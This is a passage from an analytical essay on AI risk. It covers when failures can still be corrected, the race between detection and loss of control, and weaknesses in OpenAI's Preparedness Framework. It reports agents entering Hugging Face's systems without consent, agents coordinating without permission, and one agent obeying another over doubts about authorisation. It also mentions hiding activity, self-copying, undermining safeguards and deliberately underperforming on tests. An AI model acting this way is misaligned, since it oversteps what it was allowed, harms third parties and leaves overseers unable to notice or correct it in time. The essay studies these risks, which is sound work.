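Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, and neither had the other organisations whose systems the agents entered. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm, but that did not amount to consent.

People who use an AI model accept some risk, although most of them know much less about it than the developer does, so they are roughly in the position of the first heart transplant patients. Bystanders are closer to everyone alive at the time of the Trinity test, who were never asked, although bystanders today may read about the danger in the news. It would be fairly easy to ask a few companies for permission to test their systems, but asking everyone who could die in a failure of superintelligence is a political task that no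 country has completed.

### Present systems and later ones

Present systems may belong with the engine, and superintelligence with mirror life. The July attack supports the comparison with the engine, since people survived the attack, studied it and changed their methods. The comparison with mirror life follows from what a misaligned superintelligence could do. A developer who accepted both comparisons could keep working on today's systems and still refuse to build a superintelligence until a tested remedy existed.

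The answer is roughly right, but capability alone does not decide which group a system belongs to. The outcome also depends on how quickly people can respond. They can correct a failure only if

time to notice it + time to stop it < time until nobody can reverse it.

In July OpenAI took eight days to notice what the agents were doing, which was soon enough because they were not trying to establish themselves permanently. In September a person was reviewing the alert after 18 minutes. If a system needed a week to get beyond people's control, only the September response would be fast enough. If it needed ten minutes, both would be too slow. And if the system could hide what it was doing, it might go unnoticed indefinitely.

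The same model may therefore be correctable in a sealed laboratory with good monitoring but uncorrectable in a network that people no longer understand. Nor would a superintelligence automatically be in the same category as mirror life. If Carlsmith's hope came true and the rest of the world stayed strong enough to resist any single system, people might be able to correct even a very capable one, though they would probably depend on other AI systems to do it. The July attack is discouraging on this point, because hundreds of agents that were supposed to work alone cooperated without permission. One agent paused to consider whether an action was authorised, then went ahead because another agent had told it to.

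Recursive self-improvement makes the inequality harder to satisfy even before anyone builds a superintelligence. A hidden fault could pass from one generation of AI to the next before people discovered it. New generations would also arrive faster, while some human work, such as a careful investigation, would still take weeks. The independent report on the July attack appeared more than six weeks after the attack began, while OpenAI had a candidate to replace GPT-6 Astra within a month of releasing it. Developers can therefore already finish a new model before outsiders finish studying the failure of an old one.

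Self-improving systems are therefore closer to mirror life than present systems are, although they may start out no more capable. The AI of late 2026 lies between the two, since people still direct the research while AI does a growing share of it. A developer that cites past corrections as a reason to continue would need to show that it can still notice and stop failures in time at the new speed.

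### Recognising the line

If there is a line between correctable and final failures, developers need to know when a system is about to cross it. OpenAI tries to identify that point with two thresholds, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and it requires safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ways of causing severe harm, and it also requires safeguards during development.

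The framework does not work well for the dangers that matter most here. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if, among other things, it can measure the risk. In April 2025 it tracked self-improvement, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. It put several other abilities in a separate category for further research, including a model's ability to copy itself without permission, undermine safeguards, and deliberately do badly on tests. A system with these abilities could cross the danger threshold without anyone noticing, and deliberately doing badly on tests could make the measurements of all its other abilities unreliable.

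Even when developers can measure a capability, they may not know whether it has crossed a critical threshold. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and extended its monitoring without waiting to be sure. This was cautious, but the attack on Hugging Face had happened almost a month earlier, and the model mainly responsible was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which came before Astra. The agents in that attack did serious harm by working together, which a test of a single agent might not have predicted.

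Carlsmith warns that people may not know when the first critical try is happening. They could allow for this by treating earlier systems as critical, but then they would get false alarms. Suppose the tenth generation of a system is the first that could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose also that a test misses this danger 20% of the time and wrongly flags each of the nine harmless generations as dangerous 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm before the tenth generation is then 37%.

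A company that had lost months to a false alarm would be tempted to raise the threshold, as NASA did when it accepted more and more damage to the shuttle's seals. If the company raised the threshold until false alarms stopped, the test would be more likely to miss the dangerous tenth generation, and each harmless generation before the tenth would seem to confirm that the new threshold was safe.
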